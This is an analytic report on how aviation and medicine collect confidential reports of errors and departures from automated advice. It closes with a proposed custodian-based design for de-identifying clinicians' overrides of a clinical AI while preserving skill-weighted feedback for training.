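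FOQA is the closest of the three to an override log. Software creates both records automatically, and each entry can be traced to a person who had no choice about whether to report it. Both also include uneventful cases, so an airline can calculate how often its aircraft descend too fast, just as a hospital can calculate how often its clinicians override an alert. NASA cannot calculate such rates from its reports.

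A FOQA event is something the airline has decided in advance that it does not want, but an override may be exactly what the patient needs. A closer comparison is how pilots respond to automated instructions.

### When pilots depart from collision warnings

Airliners carry a Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft. If it detects a risk of collision, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". The systems on two approaching aircraft coordinate their instructions, so a pilot who does the opposite of what TCAS instructs may move towards the other aircraft.

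Pilots may depart from these instructions only in limited circumstances. NBAA (2012), an American business aviation association, explained that international standards allow it when following the instruction would endanger the aircraft. American guidelines also allow it when the pilot has definitely seen the other aircraft.

Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, published *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* in 2022. The study used radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to measure how pilots responded to collision-avoidance advisories. According to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, pilots were following only 38% of first advisories correctly after eight seconds. They had not followed nearly 24%, and in 33% they had moved in the opposite direction to the one advised.

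Eight seconds is short, and pilots did better on some types of advisory when the advisory lasted at least 12 seconds. But they correctly followed at most 30% of instructions to climb or descend, regardless of how long the instructions lasted. About half of pilots did not climb or descend fast enough, even with the generous margin Eurocontrol allowed.

American pilots seemed to comply more often. In 2012 an official quoted by NBAA put their compliance at 65% to 70% for advisories that required a manoeuvre. That figure may use a different definition of compliance, so it does not show that American pilots actually complied more often.

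Pilots report following advisories correctly far more often than radar data shows they do. *TCAS RA Survey* received 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries about the five years to 2017. About 36% of respondents had experienced an advisory, and about 15% of those had been involved in at least one case in which the crew did not follow it or did not do so as instructed. The share of advisories not followed correctly, as pilots recalled them, was probably even lower, because some pilots had experienced several. In Eurocontrol's radar data, by contrast, 62% of advisories were not being followed correctly after eight seconds.

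Part of this gap comes from differing definitions of compliance, since a pilot who climbed too slowly may believe that they obeyed. Pilots who had ignored an advisory may also have been less willing to answer. An airline that relied on pilots to report their departures from advisories would miss most of those that radar detects.

The radar data does not record why a pilot departed from the advice, and NBAA noted the same gap in the FAA's data. A pilot who could see the other aircraft passing safely would look the same as one who panicked. Eurocontrol said its study was "not well placed" to determine whether the departures had made flying less safe. A hospital that knew its override rate but had no information about outcomes would likewise be unable to determine whether the overrides had made care less safe.

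Analysts have used these records to evaluate both the advisories and pilots' responses to them. Olszta and Olson, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined 36,689 advisories from five busy American areas to find out whether some were unnecessary. IATA, the airlines' trade association, and Eurocontrol have published guidance on using flight data to assess pilots' compliance.

The international federations of pilots and controllers called the trend in Eurocontrol's figures alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and recommended better training rather than attacking the monitoring. It probably helped that the figures identified no pilots, and that nearly everyone in aviation agrees that pilots should follow these advisories. Doctors would have less reason to accept a similar campaign urging them to follow an AI that is often wrong.

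Air traffic controllers have reacted less warmly to automatic monitoring. The FAA's regional control centres have long had software that detects when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, and controllers nicknamed it the "snitch machine". The nickname suggests resentment, but it does not show whether the software changed how controllers handled traffic. Controllers now have their own confidential reporting program, which the FAA treats separately from its waiver for pilots who report to NASA.

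### Disputes over discipline

Several large airlines lost their pilot ASAPs because the pilots' unions did not trust management. The program at Delta ended in 2006, and those at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways lapsed in late 2008. AeroSafety World's *Rebuilding ASAP* (2009) reports that all four disputes were about whether the airline treated pilots who filed reports fairly. The airlines and unions all said they supported the programs, but they disagreed about when an airline could penalise a pilot who had admitted a mistake.

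At American, the union accused the company of using the program to discipline captains for inadvertent mistakes, according to NBC DFW. At US Airways, the union left because it wanted a firmer guarantee for the future, even though its own spokesman said the airline had not disciplined any pilot for anything revealed in an ASAP report. Cranky Flier's *US Airways Pilots End ASAP Participation* (2008) explains that the company was not proposing to change the program either. A hospital could therefore lose its clinicians' cooperation if they believe it might punish them, even if it has not punished anyone.

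Each program expired after two years unless the airline, the union and the FAA all agreed to renew it, so a union in such a dispute could simply let the program lapse.

People in the industry disagreed about whether to keep this arrangement. William Voss, who led the Flight Safety Foundation, wanted to abolish the renewals because ASAP had become too important to depend on them. Rory Kay, the safety chairman of the main pilots' union, thought some form of renewal was necessary because new managers and union officials had to earn each other's trust. The FAA later adopted something close to a compromise in its 2020 guidance, which lets programs continue indefinitely, with a review every two years, but allows any party to withdraw at any time.

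The failures were serious but not typical. Nearly 170 programs were running at more than 70 companies at the end of 2008, and Delta agreed to restore its program in January 2009.

### The Comair court order

Unions can negotiate with an airline about discipline, but neither can promise that a court won't demand the reports. On August 27, 2006, a Comair jet tried to take off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky. The runway was too short, and the crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board. Lawyers for the victims' families asked for Comair's ASAP reports to help show that the airline's safety practices had been lax.

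Comair argued that the reports should be legally privileged, so that the families' lawyers could not demand them as evidence. Without this privilege, the airline said, the program would "wither and die". In February 2008, Judge Forester upheld an order to hand over the reports (*In re Air Crash at Lexington, Kentucky, August 27, 2006*).

Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008), a law firm's summary, explains the court's reasoning. Congress had restricted the public release of safety information that airlines gave the FAA, but had not given ASAP reports a privilege in lawsuits. The regulations also expressly allowed court-ordered disclosure. Because the families' lawyers would receive the reports under a confidentiality order, the court did not consider this a public release. The judge wrote that if disclosure endangered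 safety, Comair should ask Congress or the FAA to change the law.

Comair handed over the reports in March, according to AIN's *Comair ruling threat to safety, says RAA* (2008). Southwest Airlines had warned the court that employees who feared civil lawsuits would be "much less likely to report potential safety problems" (Claims Journal, 2008). Comair said it would keep its program, but the pilots' part lapsed later that year because of the dispute over discipline, not the court order.

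There is also a good case for disclosure. *The Erosion of Secrecy in Air Disaster Litigation* (Rapoport and Teich, 2011) describes what the families' lawyers learned from Comair's other records. In January 2003, a Comair crew in Texas took off from the wrong runway, and the captain reported it to the company. The FAA later recommended that pilots check their instruments before take-off to confirm they were on the right runway. A Comair captain who chaired a union safety committee testified that he had urged the company to add this check, and that it had not done so by the time of the crash.

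Rapoport was the lead trial lawyer for the one family whose case went to trial, so he is hardly neutral. But his example shows how confidentiality can protect both the employees who report a problem and a company that ignores their warnings. The captain's report about Texas was not an ASAP report, so it does not show that the families needed the ASAP reports to make their case. A hospital could protect the identities of clinicians who overrode an AI and still be required to disclose how many had warned about the same fault and how the hospital responded.

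The FAA still protects the ASAP information it holds from public requests. FAA (2023) requires other government agencies that receive the information to do the same, subject to the exceptions in the law and regulations that the Comair court considered.

### Just culture in Europe

Many of these disputes are about where to draw the line between an honest mistake and misconduct. People in aviation call a workplace that draws this line fairly a *just culture*. According to AeroSafety World, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, says punishment "serves little purpose from a safety perspective" but may sometimes be necessary. In a just culture, employees usually escape punishment for unintentional errors but not for unacceptable behaviour.

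European Union Regulation 376/2014 requires aviation professionals to report certain serious events, normally within 72 hours, and requires employers to accept voluntary reports about other events. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of these reports unless the staff acted wilfully or seriously disregarded an obvious risk. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may bring charges after an accident.

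This differs from the American approach in two ways that would matter for override records. American ASAPs are voluntary agreements, so pilots can lose their protection when their union and airline are in dispute, but European employers must follow the regulation with or without a staff agreement. European law also combines protection with a duty to report, whereas an American employee can usually choose whether to file an ASAP report. Clinicians whose software logs every override have no such choice, so the European combination is the better model for a hospital. But someone must still decide what the law counts as a serious disregard for risk, and clinicians may worry about who that will be.

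### Whether protection increases reporting

The evidence that people in aviation report more when they have protection is thin, although nearly everyone in the field believes it. The most dramatic figure is an estimate by the Flight Safety Foundation and others that about 98% of the information from voluntary programs would disappear if participants faced prosecution and penalties. AeroSafety World, the foundation's magazine, does not explain how they calculated it. The foundation was campaigning for legal protection at the time, so the number is best treated as an expression of concern.

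Airlines and pilots' associations also told the FAA that they would stop participating in FOQA unless the agency's regulations included protection from penalties. This is better evidence, because they could have carried out the threat. But they were negotiating for a rule they wanted, and the FAA granted it, so we don't know whether they would have stopped.

NASA receives 11,000 reports a month, which shows that a protected system can attract many reports, but the figure doesn't show how many reports pilots would have sent without the protection. It also reflects the combined effects of anonymity, independence from the FAA and the waiver of penalties, so a hospital cannot use it to work out which of these it most needs to copy.

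The Comair order weakened the protection at a known time, so it might have provided a useful test. The prediction that ASAP would wither and die was wrong for the industry as a whole. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports that year in its program alone. But reporting could have fallen without collapsing. A fair test would compare the number and seriousness of reports before and after February 2008, allowing for how much each airline flew.

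Even an obvious change in the number of reports is hard to interpret. The foundation's members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June, while the number involving regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation suggested that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the earlier figures, that safety had improved, or that fewer employees were taking part. AIN (2025) considered lower participation a more likely explanation because reporting to other systems remained high.

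At least some of the fall in reports was temporary. Members filed about 1,007 reports in the second half of the year, more than the 876 they would have filed had they continued at 146 a month. The foundation called the year's lower total encouraging but said it would watch for "Reporting Fatigue".

An airline with FOQA can tell whether a drop in pilots' reports reflects safer flying or less willingness to report. Suppose its recorders detect 200 unusually fast approaches in January and 200 in June, while pilots' reports of them fall from 80 to 50. Fast approaches are as common as before, so pilots must have become less willing to report them. If the recorders instead detected 125 in June, pilots would still be reporting 40% of them, and the drop in reports would reflect safer flying.

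## How medicine collects reports of error and disagreement

In 2005, Congress gave American hospitals the kind of legal privilege that Comair wanted three years later, when a court ordered the airline to hand over its employees' reports. The privilege protects analyses that hospitals prepare for outside safety experts, but not the ordinary medical record, where overrides are usually recorded.

### A privilege for safety reports

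The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act lets a hospital send information about errors to a *patient safety organisation* (PSO), a public or private body that analyses it and advises the hospital on preventing more errors. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists the organisations that qualify. Hospitals choose whether to work with a PSO, and health insurers cannot be PSOs.

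Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose and the hospital's safety team investigates. If the team writes its analysis for the PSO and sends it there, the analysis becomes *patient safety work product*. Under the U.S. Code, the patient's lawyers cannot demand it or use it as evidence, a licensing board cannot use it to discipline the nurse, and a journalist cannot get it through a freedom of information request. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses a version that identifies the people involved can be fined up to $10,000 each time.

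The privilege has an exception for criminal trials, but a judge must first read the document in private and find that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A prosecutor in a case like RaDonda Vaught's could still obtain a privileged document this way.

An employer may not dismiss employees, or refuse to promote them, for reporting something in good faith. But this protects only the person who reports, so if an analyst sends the PSO a list of overrides, the ban would not protect the clinicians on the list. A Senate bill, the *Patient Safety and Whistleblower Protections Act*, would make the ban easier to enforce. If an employer punished a health worker within 180 days of a safety report, courts would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.

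### Why an override log is probably not protected

The statute excludes the patient's medical record and "any other original patient or provider record" from the privilege. It also excludes information that exists separately from the hospital's process for reporting to a PSO. Sending the PSO a copy of that information does not make it privileged.

What matters is why someone prepared the information, as HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016) explains with an example about allergies. A hospital notes every allergic reaction in patients' records. It then compiles a list of those patients, only for the PSO, to check whether staff followed a new safety procedure. The list could be privileged, but the records it came from could not. The same reasoning would probably apply to overrides as follows, although a court could disagree:

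| Information | Privileged? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An override and typed reason in the patient's record | No | It is an original record |
| A copy of the override log sent to a PSO | No | The original exists separately |
| A doctor's account of an override, written only for the PSO | Probably | The doctor prepared it for reporting |
| Pharmacists' verdicts on 200 overrides, written only for the PSO | Probably | The pharmacists prepared them for reporting |
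| The same verdicts, written for staff appraisals as well | No | They have another purpose |
| What a nurse remembers about the override | No | A witness can still testify |

A hospital that asks clinicians to type their reasons into the alert window therefore collects its most candid data where that data has the least legal protection. It could invite them to explain selected overrides on a separate form for the patient safety organization (PSO), but using those forms to rank staff would risk their legal privilege.

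Congress set this boundary so that injured patients would not lose access to records they could already obtain. A patient whose doctor rejected a correct warning has a strong interest in knowing that the doctor did so.

A patient safety organization (PSO) can share data that does not identify any patient, clinician or reporter, for example with researchers or a software developer. The shared version loses its legal privilege. This matters less without names, but a lawyer who already knows about a case might still recognise it.

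### Why hospitals distrust the privilege

More than half of American acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organization (PSO) in 2019, and nearly all of them found it valuable. But uncertainty over the legal protection caused difficulty for about a quarter. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), some hospitals still avoid PSOs because they fear a court will not uphold the privilege, and some that have joined hold back reports.

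These fears have some basis. Hospitals told the inspectors that state officials had asked for protected documents, and state courts have interpreted the act differently. But the inspectors interviewed only five PSOs and four hospitals, so they could not measure how many reports distrust had prevented.

Distrust has also weakened the national database that PSOs can contribute to. In 2022 it received 200,110 reports, while one PSO said it collected 500,000 a year. Only three of the 44 PSOs that worked with hospitals contributed. Some hospitals worried that HHS would punish them for what they shared, even though a contractor removes identifying details and HHS agencies never see the identified versions. Many PSOs also held back because converting their data to the required format cost money and brought little useful analysis in return.

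The inspectors suggested that hospitals could run the same search on their own data and send only the results. A national body could then learn how often clinicians rejected a certain type of warning without receiving any patient records.

Some patient advocates had the opposite worry and told the inspectors that hospitals might send events to a PSO just to hide them from patients and families. The inspectors did not establish whether this happens.

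By March 2026, AHRQ had acted on two of the inspectors' four recommendations, including one to clarify how the national database may use hospitals' reports, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's page on the report. Two PSOs left the program that year. AHRQ announced in *Patient Safety Organizations* (2026) that Vizient's PSO had given up its listing, and AHRQ removed the listing of symplr's PSO in April. An organisation can leave for any reason, so these departures are weak evidence about how well the program is working.

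### England's national system

England collects far more reports in one place. Its National Reporting and Learning System opened in October 2003 and gathered about 30 million records, mostly from hospitals, according to NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems*. NHS England closed the system on June 30, 2024 because its technology was old.

The replacement, Learn from Patient Safety Events, began in July 2021 and receives about 3 million records a year. Staff, patients and the public can use it to record good care as well as mistakes. Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England patient safety event data quarterly publication* reports that it received 829,300 records in the first three months of 2026, 97% of them safety incidents.

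Recording is still largely voluntary. General practices must connect to the new system under their contracts, but only 2,192 of England's 6,267 practices had registered by December 2024, and 982 had recorded an incident. A hospital group that requires clinicians to install a feedback tool for its AI could easily find that only a minority install it and fewer still use it.

The number of reports can rise without care becoming more dangerous. English organisations recorded 183,756 incidents in January 2021 and 249,601 in December 2024, and NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* attributes the long-term growth mainly to better recording. The change of system also affected how severe incidents appeared to be. The monthly average of incidents with no physical harm rose by 3% from the old system to the new one, while the average for fatal incidents rose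 by 128%, from 558 to 1,273.

NHS England thinks it unlikely that harm really increased this much. Under the old system, organisations could check how severe an incident was before uploading the report, whereas the new system receives each report immediately. Some staff were also unfamiliar with the new form. A redesigned override button could likewise change a hospital's override figures even if the AI and the clinicians stayed the same.

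Regulators have used patient safety incident reports to assess individual hospitals. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, and they advised against judging safety by the number of reports. Hospitals whose staff believed reports stayed confidential tended to report more, but the correlation was weak.

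### NASA's scheme for veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tried to bring NASA's aviation reporting system into medicine. It already had an internal system in which staff reported errors to their own hospital, and a national centre received the data without names. In 2000 it added the Patient Safety Reporting System, in which NASA received the reports as an outside party, and the two agencies introduced it nationally in April 2002.

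A nurse who nearly gave the wrong drug could mail a report form to NASA, which returned the strip of the form bearing the nurse's name, as it does for pilots. NASA's *Patient Safety Reporting System* says that no reporter's identity has ever leaked. But NASA could not offer nurses anything like the waiver of penalties that encourages pilots to report.

The NASA system also had less power to fix the problems reported to it. NASA could send a bulletin to every VA hospital, whereas the VA's internal system required staff to investigate serious events, write an action plan and reply promptly to the person who reported. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) compared eight federal systems and found that NASA's involved the least follow-up.

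The VA put most of its money into its internal system. Its spending on NASA's scheme fell from $3 million in 2003 to $1.4 million in 2008, while the budget of its own safety office grew from $4.3 million to $10 million, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration's National Patient Safety Program* (2009). By then the internal system had collected 154,000 individual reports and more than 400,000 events, such as falls, that staff reviewed in groups. The total number of safety reports and investigations later passed one million, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *About the National Center for Patient Safety*.

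The VA now shares a reporting system with military hospitals (Military Health System, *Defense Health Agency, Veterans Health Administration Collaboration Standardizes Patient Safety Reporting*, 2024). NASA still offers its scheme to public and private hospitals, but only by prior arrangement. An internal system can grow simply because managers expect staff to use it, so the VA's experience does not prove that clinicians can do without an outside recipient for their reports.

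### How much goes unreported

Even large reporting systems miss most errors. The VA's inspectors quoted an estimate that staff report only 10% to 20% of errors, and that 90% to 95% of those reported cause no harm. Out of 1,000 errors, staff would report 100 to 200, including 5 to 20 that harmed someone.

Federal inspectors reviewed the care of 770 Medicare patients who left the hospital in October 2018, found 299 harmful events, and asked the hospitals which ones they had known about. The hospitals had missed 49%, compared with 86% in a 2012 study, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. The newer study also counted events that hospitals caught through monitoring other than staff reports, which may explain part of the improvement.

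Hospital staff had not thought of 46% of the missed events as reportable harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness, according to OR Manager (2025). Fear was not among the main explanations they gave, though they might be reluctant to tell a federal inspector that they were afraid. But confidentiality alone would not lead clinicians to report harm they don't recognise or AI errors they don't notice.

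In other research, fear of punishment matters more. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies it as a major deterrent to reporting, made worse by lack of time and feedback. Hospitals often do little with the reports they have. Of the 48 detected harmful events that inspectors had enough information about, hospitals had investigated 17 and made changes after 11, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

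### When one radiologist disagrees with another

Radiologists have long recorded disagreement between experts. When a patient has a new scan, the radiologist usually compares it with the last one and reads the earlier report. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, which began in the early 2000s, the radiologist also scores the earlier reading. This adds little work, but the reviewer may have an advantage over the first reader, because a small shadow on last year's scan can be obvious once it has grown.

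RADPEER originally had four scores. Since 2016 it has had three:

| Score | Meaning |
|---:|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the earlier reading |
| 2 | The reviewer disagrees, but the miss was understandable |
| 3 | The reviewer disagrees, and a radiologist should usually have got it right |

The reviewer can add "a" to a 2 or a 3 if the difference was unlikely to matter to the patient, or "b" if it was likely to. Missing a lung tumour that most colleagues would have seen would be a 3b.

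The score is therefore a judgment of the radiologist as well as the reading. Hospitals used the results for the regular evaluations of each doctor required by the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits American hospitals. A reviewer who gave a 3 could be adding to the file of a colleague who might review the reviewer's own readings the next month.

In *Peer Feedback, Learning, and Improvement*, Larson, Donnelly and colleagues (2017) argued that radiologists should separate learning from performance assessment, because scoring discourages people from discussing errors openly. Bender and colleagues (2012) had found that radiologists often scored the same discrepancy differently, so a bad score could reflect a strict reviewer as much as a poor reading.

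Itri, Donithan and Patel (2018), in *Random Versus Nonrandom Peer Review*, compared two ways of finding errors at one academic centre over a year. In the first, radiologists scored randomly chosen cases. In the second, they submitted errors they came across during ordinary work.

| | Random cases | Submitted cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| No discrepancy | 1,646 | 0 |
| Minor discrepancy | 44 | 60 |
| Significant discrepancy | 0 | 94 |
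| Major discrepancy | 0 | 36 |
| **Total** | **1,690** | **190** |

Random review found no serious discrepancies. If the true rate had been 1%, the reviewers should have found about 17, and they would almost never have found none by chance. The figures don't show whether serious errors were rarer than about one in 560 or the reviewers were reluctant to give colleagues bad scores.

### Learning without scores

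Many departments have replaced scored review with *peer learning*. A radiologist who notices an instructive case, including an excellent catch by a colleague, submits it to a coordinator. The coordinator shares it privately with the radiologist who made the original reading, then presents the best cases to the whole department without names. Nobody scores the cases, and managers handle serious concerns about a doctor's competence through a separate process.

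*Transition From Peer Review to Peer Learning* (Donnelly, Dorfman and colleagues, 2018) describes this change at a children's hospital. In the first 16 months, radiologists reviewed 12,197 cases and found 1,140 learning opportunities. They found learning opportunities in 96.3% of the cases that colleagues had submitted, but in only 3.9% of the randomly chosen ones. These percentages imply that about 720 submitted cases, or 6% of all cases reviewed, supplied roughly 60% of the learning opportunities.

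The number of submissions per month rose over the period, and radiologists described the new process as non-punitive. They may have been holding back before, but there was no comparison department, so easier software, reminders or enthusiasm for a new programme could also have raised the number. The counts before and after such a change are also not directly comparable, because a "learning opportunity" is a looser category than a scored discrepancy.

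Cases submitted for peer learning, like pilots' voluntary reports, can't be used to measure how often mistakes happen. A department that wants an error rate still needs random review, preferably by someone with no reason to protect a colleague. A hospital could likewise ask clinicians to submit the AI errors they find most instructive and also run a random audit.

The American College of Radiology now accepts peer learning as an alternative to scored review when it accredits departments. Without this change, a department that dropped scores might have had trouble keeping its accreditation.

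### The Bawa-Garba case

British doctors in training keep an electronic portfolio that their supervisors read. In it they write *reflections*, short accounts of difficult cases and what they would do differently. In early 2018, many trainees came to believe that a doctor could go to prison because of what they had written in a reflection.

Six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis at Leicester Royal Infirmary in February 2011. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician who had recently returned from maternity leave, was looking after him on a badly stretched shift. In November 2015 a jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge gave her a suspended sentence. A medical tribunal suspended her from practice for a year. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike her off the medical register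 in January 2018. The Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August.

After the High Court's decision, reports spread that prosecutors had used her reflections against her, and some doctors announced they would stop writing reflections. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, said her portfolio was not part of the evidence before the jury. Her consultant had separately used a training form to record a discussion with her about the death, and this probably added to the confusion.

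The fear had some basis. In 2016, training officials in London had warned junior doctors about a different case, in which a trainee handed over a written reflection on request and lawyers then used it against the trainee in court. British law gave such writing no special privilege.

The effect on doctors' behaviour is harder to measure. In a 2018 survey of almost 8,000 doctors by the British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, more than half worried about being blamed for failures of the system, and about half said they practised defensively. These answers show widespread anxiety, but not how many doctors left mistakes out of their portfolios, and doctors were already worried about work pressure before the case. Comparing the number of reflections about errors before and after January 2018 would give better evidence, although doctors could have written just as many but made them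 blander.

The UK government asked Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law treats fatal medical errors. His review, published in June 2018, recommended removing the General Medical Council's power to demand reflective writing from doctors under investigation. The council said it did not ask for such material anyway. The government accepted the recommendation. The review did not propose a legal privilege to protect reflective writing from the courts, which can still order its disclosure.

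Later that year the GMC and other medical bodies told doctors to leave out details that could identify patients and to focus on what they had learned instead of giving a full account of events. This makes a reflection safer to write but less useful for finding the fault. For example, "I learned to question automated advice" would protect a doctor better than "the software ignored the potassium result", but only the second would help a developer.

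### Reporting problems with AI

In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group that includes hospitals and technology companies, recommended in *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* that hospitals voluntarily and confidentially report AI safety events to an independent organisation. That organisation would share the lessons without naming the hospital. Examples of such events include unsafe recommendations, biased outputs and a sharp fall in performance after an update.

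They propose that hospitals use existing reporting systems rather than build a new one. A hospital can record the event in its own incident system and send details without names to a patient safety organization (PSO). If the AI is a regulated medical device, the hospital can also report the event to the Food and Drug Administration. They favor voluntary reporting partly because it could avoid regulation that might hold back innovation, which is a different aim from finding as many errors as possible.

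So far, more guidance than reporting has followed. The Joint Commission and CHAI planned practical playbooks and a voluntary certification based on them. The American Hospital Association's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance* (2025) gave the end of that year as the expected date for the playbooks. *New guidance on responsible use of AI*, published in JAMA in April 2026, repeated the advice to report to independent bodies. The original guidance called CHAI's Health AI Registry "upcoming". The National Law Review has since described it as a registry that combines blinded reports from different hospitals, but that description doesn't show how many reports it receives.

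These routes also depend on someone recognising an override as a safety event. If an AI recommends ten times the right dose and a doctor corrects it, the patient is unharmed and the doctor may see nothing to report. The override log would contain the correction, but an independent body would learn of it only if the hospital searched the log for such cases.

The hospital would also have to tell the company that makes the AI, since a PSO cannot repair the software. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling the company, but a report that staff prepare for it is not privileged in the way that one prepared only for a PSO can be. To get the software repaired and keep the privilege, a hospital would need to write two documents and leave the doctor's candid account out of the company's.

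## Collecting overrides without exposing the expert

A software company can fix a bad recommendation without knowing which clinician rejected it. Hospital systems usually record the name anyway, and a developer who wants to give skilled clinicians' overrides more weight needs some way to link each clinician's decisions together. The people treating the patient have to know who decided what, so no design can hide an override from everyone, but a hospital can limit who sees the name, for how long and for what purpose.

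### The path of one record

One possible design combines aviation practices with statistical methods for publishing figures about small groups. Both have long histories, but their combined effect on clinicians' willingness to override an AI is unproven.

When the clinician rejects the SGLT2 inhibitor and refers the 67-year-old patient to a cardiologist, they click "reject" and the software finds the referral among the orders that follow. Accepting also takes one click, so neither choice requires extra work. The clinician can add a comment but doesn't have to, and without one, the feedback to the model doesn't include the reason for the referral. At this point the clinician's name has almost no protection, because colleagues can see in the patient's chart who ordered the referral, and IT staff can look up the login. The hospital can't simply stop keeping these records, because American privacy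 rules require it to be able to examine activity in systems that hold patients' data.

The software then sends the record to a *custodian*, a body separate from the employer and the regulator. The custodian holds identified records and releases only protected versions, a role like that of NASA or an airline's gatekeeper. The custodian's staff could identify the clinician, and a court could order them to do so. Managers could still work backwards from the chart to find out who it was, but they would have to search patient by patient. This protection disappears if the hospital also keeps its own searchable override log.

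The custodian holds the record until it can add the 90-day outcome, so the developer learns in June about a decision made in March and may have replaced the model by then.

Before releasing the record, the custodian carries out *de-identification*, which means removing details that would show who the expert was. It replaces the name with a pseudonym and makes some other details less exact:

| Field | Patient's chart | Custodian's file | Developer's copy |
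|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Name, age 67 | Chart number, age 67 | Age 65–69 |
| Clinician | Name | Name and pseudonym | K52 |
| Date | March 3, 10:42 | March 3 | January–March |
| Place | Named clinic | Named clinic | Type of clinic and payment contract |
| Decision | Referral to cardiology | Rejection, then referral | Rejection, then referral |
| Outcome | Full history | No admission within 90 days | No admission within 90 days |

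Someone with only the developer's copy would struggle to name the clinician. But some companies also run their software inside the hospital, and an employee with access to the charts could try to identify the clinician by searching for a patient with the same test results. The contract should forbid this, and the company should keep its copy separate from the charts. The model also loses some detail. For example, if an update caused bad advice for a single afternoon, the developer could not see that the overrides all happened within a few hours.

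A permanent pseudonym becomes less protective as records accumulate. After a year, K52 might be recognisable as the only nurse practitioner who treats heart failure and often consults a particular specialist. The custodian can reduce this risk by giving every clinician a new pseudonym every three months. It has to change patients' codes at the same time, because a patient who saw K52 in March and A17 in April probably saw the same clinician twice. The developer then can't follow a patient or clinician for longer than three months, except through outcomes that the custodian adds.

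### Reports, deletion and personnel use

Managers also need information about the system, but group figures are usually enough. The custodian might publish override figures only for groups of at least ten clinicians, but a reader could still work out one person's overrides by comparing reports. Suppose one report shows 90 overrides among 12 clinicians, and another shows 62 among the 11 nurses in that group. Both groups are large enough to report, but the difference shows that the only doctor made 28 overrides. The custodian must therefore check each new report against those already released.

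A minimum group size also fails to conceal individual behaviour when everyone in the group does the same thing. If 12 clinicians override every alert of one kind, the group's 100% rate reveals what each of them did. Minimums don't affect the training data, but they make it harder to evaluate the AI in small specialties. A hospital with two paediatric cardiologists would get no separate figure for them, even if the AI consistently gave them bad advice. Combining data from several hospitals would help if they use the same version of the software.

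The custodian should also delete names on a date fixed in advance, perhaps a year after the decision. After that, neither its staff nor a court could get the name from its files, although both might still find it in the chart. The deletion has to be routine because a hospital that expects a lawsuit normally has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and deleting a record after a complaint could look like a cover-up. But if patients' two-year outcomes showed that the skill estimates were wrong, the custodian could no longer recalculate them for the old decisions. Deleting the data also doesn't remove what the model has already learned from it.

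The hospital promises not to use override records in appraisals, pay, shifts or discipline. Managers can reconstruct an override from the chart, so the promise has to cover reconstructed records as well as those the custodian holds. Clinicians may doubt the promise, so the custodian could log every search for a clinician's name and let that clinician see who made it.

The ban doesn't harm the model, but it rules out some help for clinicians. A supervisor could not use the skills dashboard that Singh and colleagues propose, or coach the people with the worst figures, as Penda did. The custodian could instead send clinicians their own results privately and let them decide whether to ask for help, though some of those who most need it would probably not ask.

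### Whether pseudonyms can preserve skill weighting

A stable pseudonym is enough for weighting feedback by each expert's skill, but a changing one may leave too few decisions under each pseudonym to estimate that skill. Suppose a clinician receives 500 recommendations a week, the middle of the range Singh and colleagues estimate, and 5% of them concern heart failure. Assume the clinician makes the right choice in 80% of those cases and, for simplicity, that the cases are independent and someone can tell which choices were right.

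| New pseudonym every | Heart failure decisions per pseudonym | 95% margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Week | 25 | 16 points |
| Three months | 325 | 4 points |
| Year | 1,300 | 2 points |

Changing each clinician's pseudonym weekly would make it hard to distinguish a good clinician from an average one. Changing it every three months would preserve most of the useful information about common conditions. But for a condition that accounts for one recommendation in a thousand, it would leave only six or seven decisions per pseudonym, too few for a useful estimate.

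The custodian could carry a skill score over from the old pseudonym to the new one. But an exact score such as 0.7318 would be distinctive enough to show that pseudonym K52 had become A17. Rounding scores so that many clinicians have the same one would avoid this.

The custodian could instead calculate the weights itself. The developer sends it the current reward model, and the custodian compares the model's predictions with each clinician's decisions. It then returns each record with a weight and no pseudonym. This preserves the alternating calculation that Singh and colleagues propose without showing the developer which decisions came from the same clinician.

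Rounding the weights too coarsely can make the wrong answer win. In the earlier example, 15 skilled clinicians with a weight of 5.5 outvote 35 less skilled ones with a weight of 2, so the correct drug beats referral by 82.5 to 70. If the custodian rounds the higher weight down to 5, the drug still wins by 75 to 70. If the custodian rounds it down to 4, referral wins by 70 to 60, and the model is trained to recommend referral instead of the drug.

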